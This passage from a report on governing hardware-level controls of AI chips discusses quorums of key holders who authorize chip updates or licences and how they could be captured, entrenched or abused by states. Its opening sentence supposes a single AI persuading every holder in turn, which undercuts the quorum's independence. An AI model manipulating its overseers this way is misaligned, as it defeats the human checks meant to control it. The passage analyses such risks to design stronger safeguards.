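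Persuasion also weakens the independence that a quorum depends on, because the same AI can approach every holder. If each of seven holders independently has a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least three do is 2.6%, but it rises to 10% if an argument that convinces one holder convinces them all.

### Power over the holders

Whoever appoints the holders may be able to control what they sign. An official who chooses three of the seven could pick people who will sign whatever he wants. Several organizations should therefore share the appointments, and none should choose enough holders for a quorum.

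A quorum might also entrench itself, because *Technical Options* allows an update to change who may approve later updates. A group that controlled the quorum once could then exclude everyone else permanently. Changing the holders should therefore require more signatures than issuing a routine mandate, and a delay before the change takes effect would give others time to object.

Holders of the keys that authorize AI chips could have power over whole industries. If only one government issued licences, it could switch off the computers of a critic or a foreign rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to withhold one to disable it. But then any one of them could keep a dangerous project running. They also consider permanent baseline rules that always allow small-scale computing, which they compare to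 a bill of rights. But if those rules contained a mistake, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

Another option is to give nobody the power to stop the chips. The guarantee processors would only produce evidence of how owners had used their chips, and governments would decide how to respond to violations. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement could be more stable than one with enforced rules. If one state broke it, the others could abandon it immediately, without first defeating the restrictions on their own chips.
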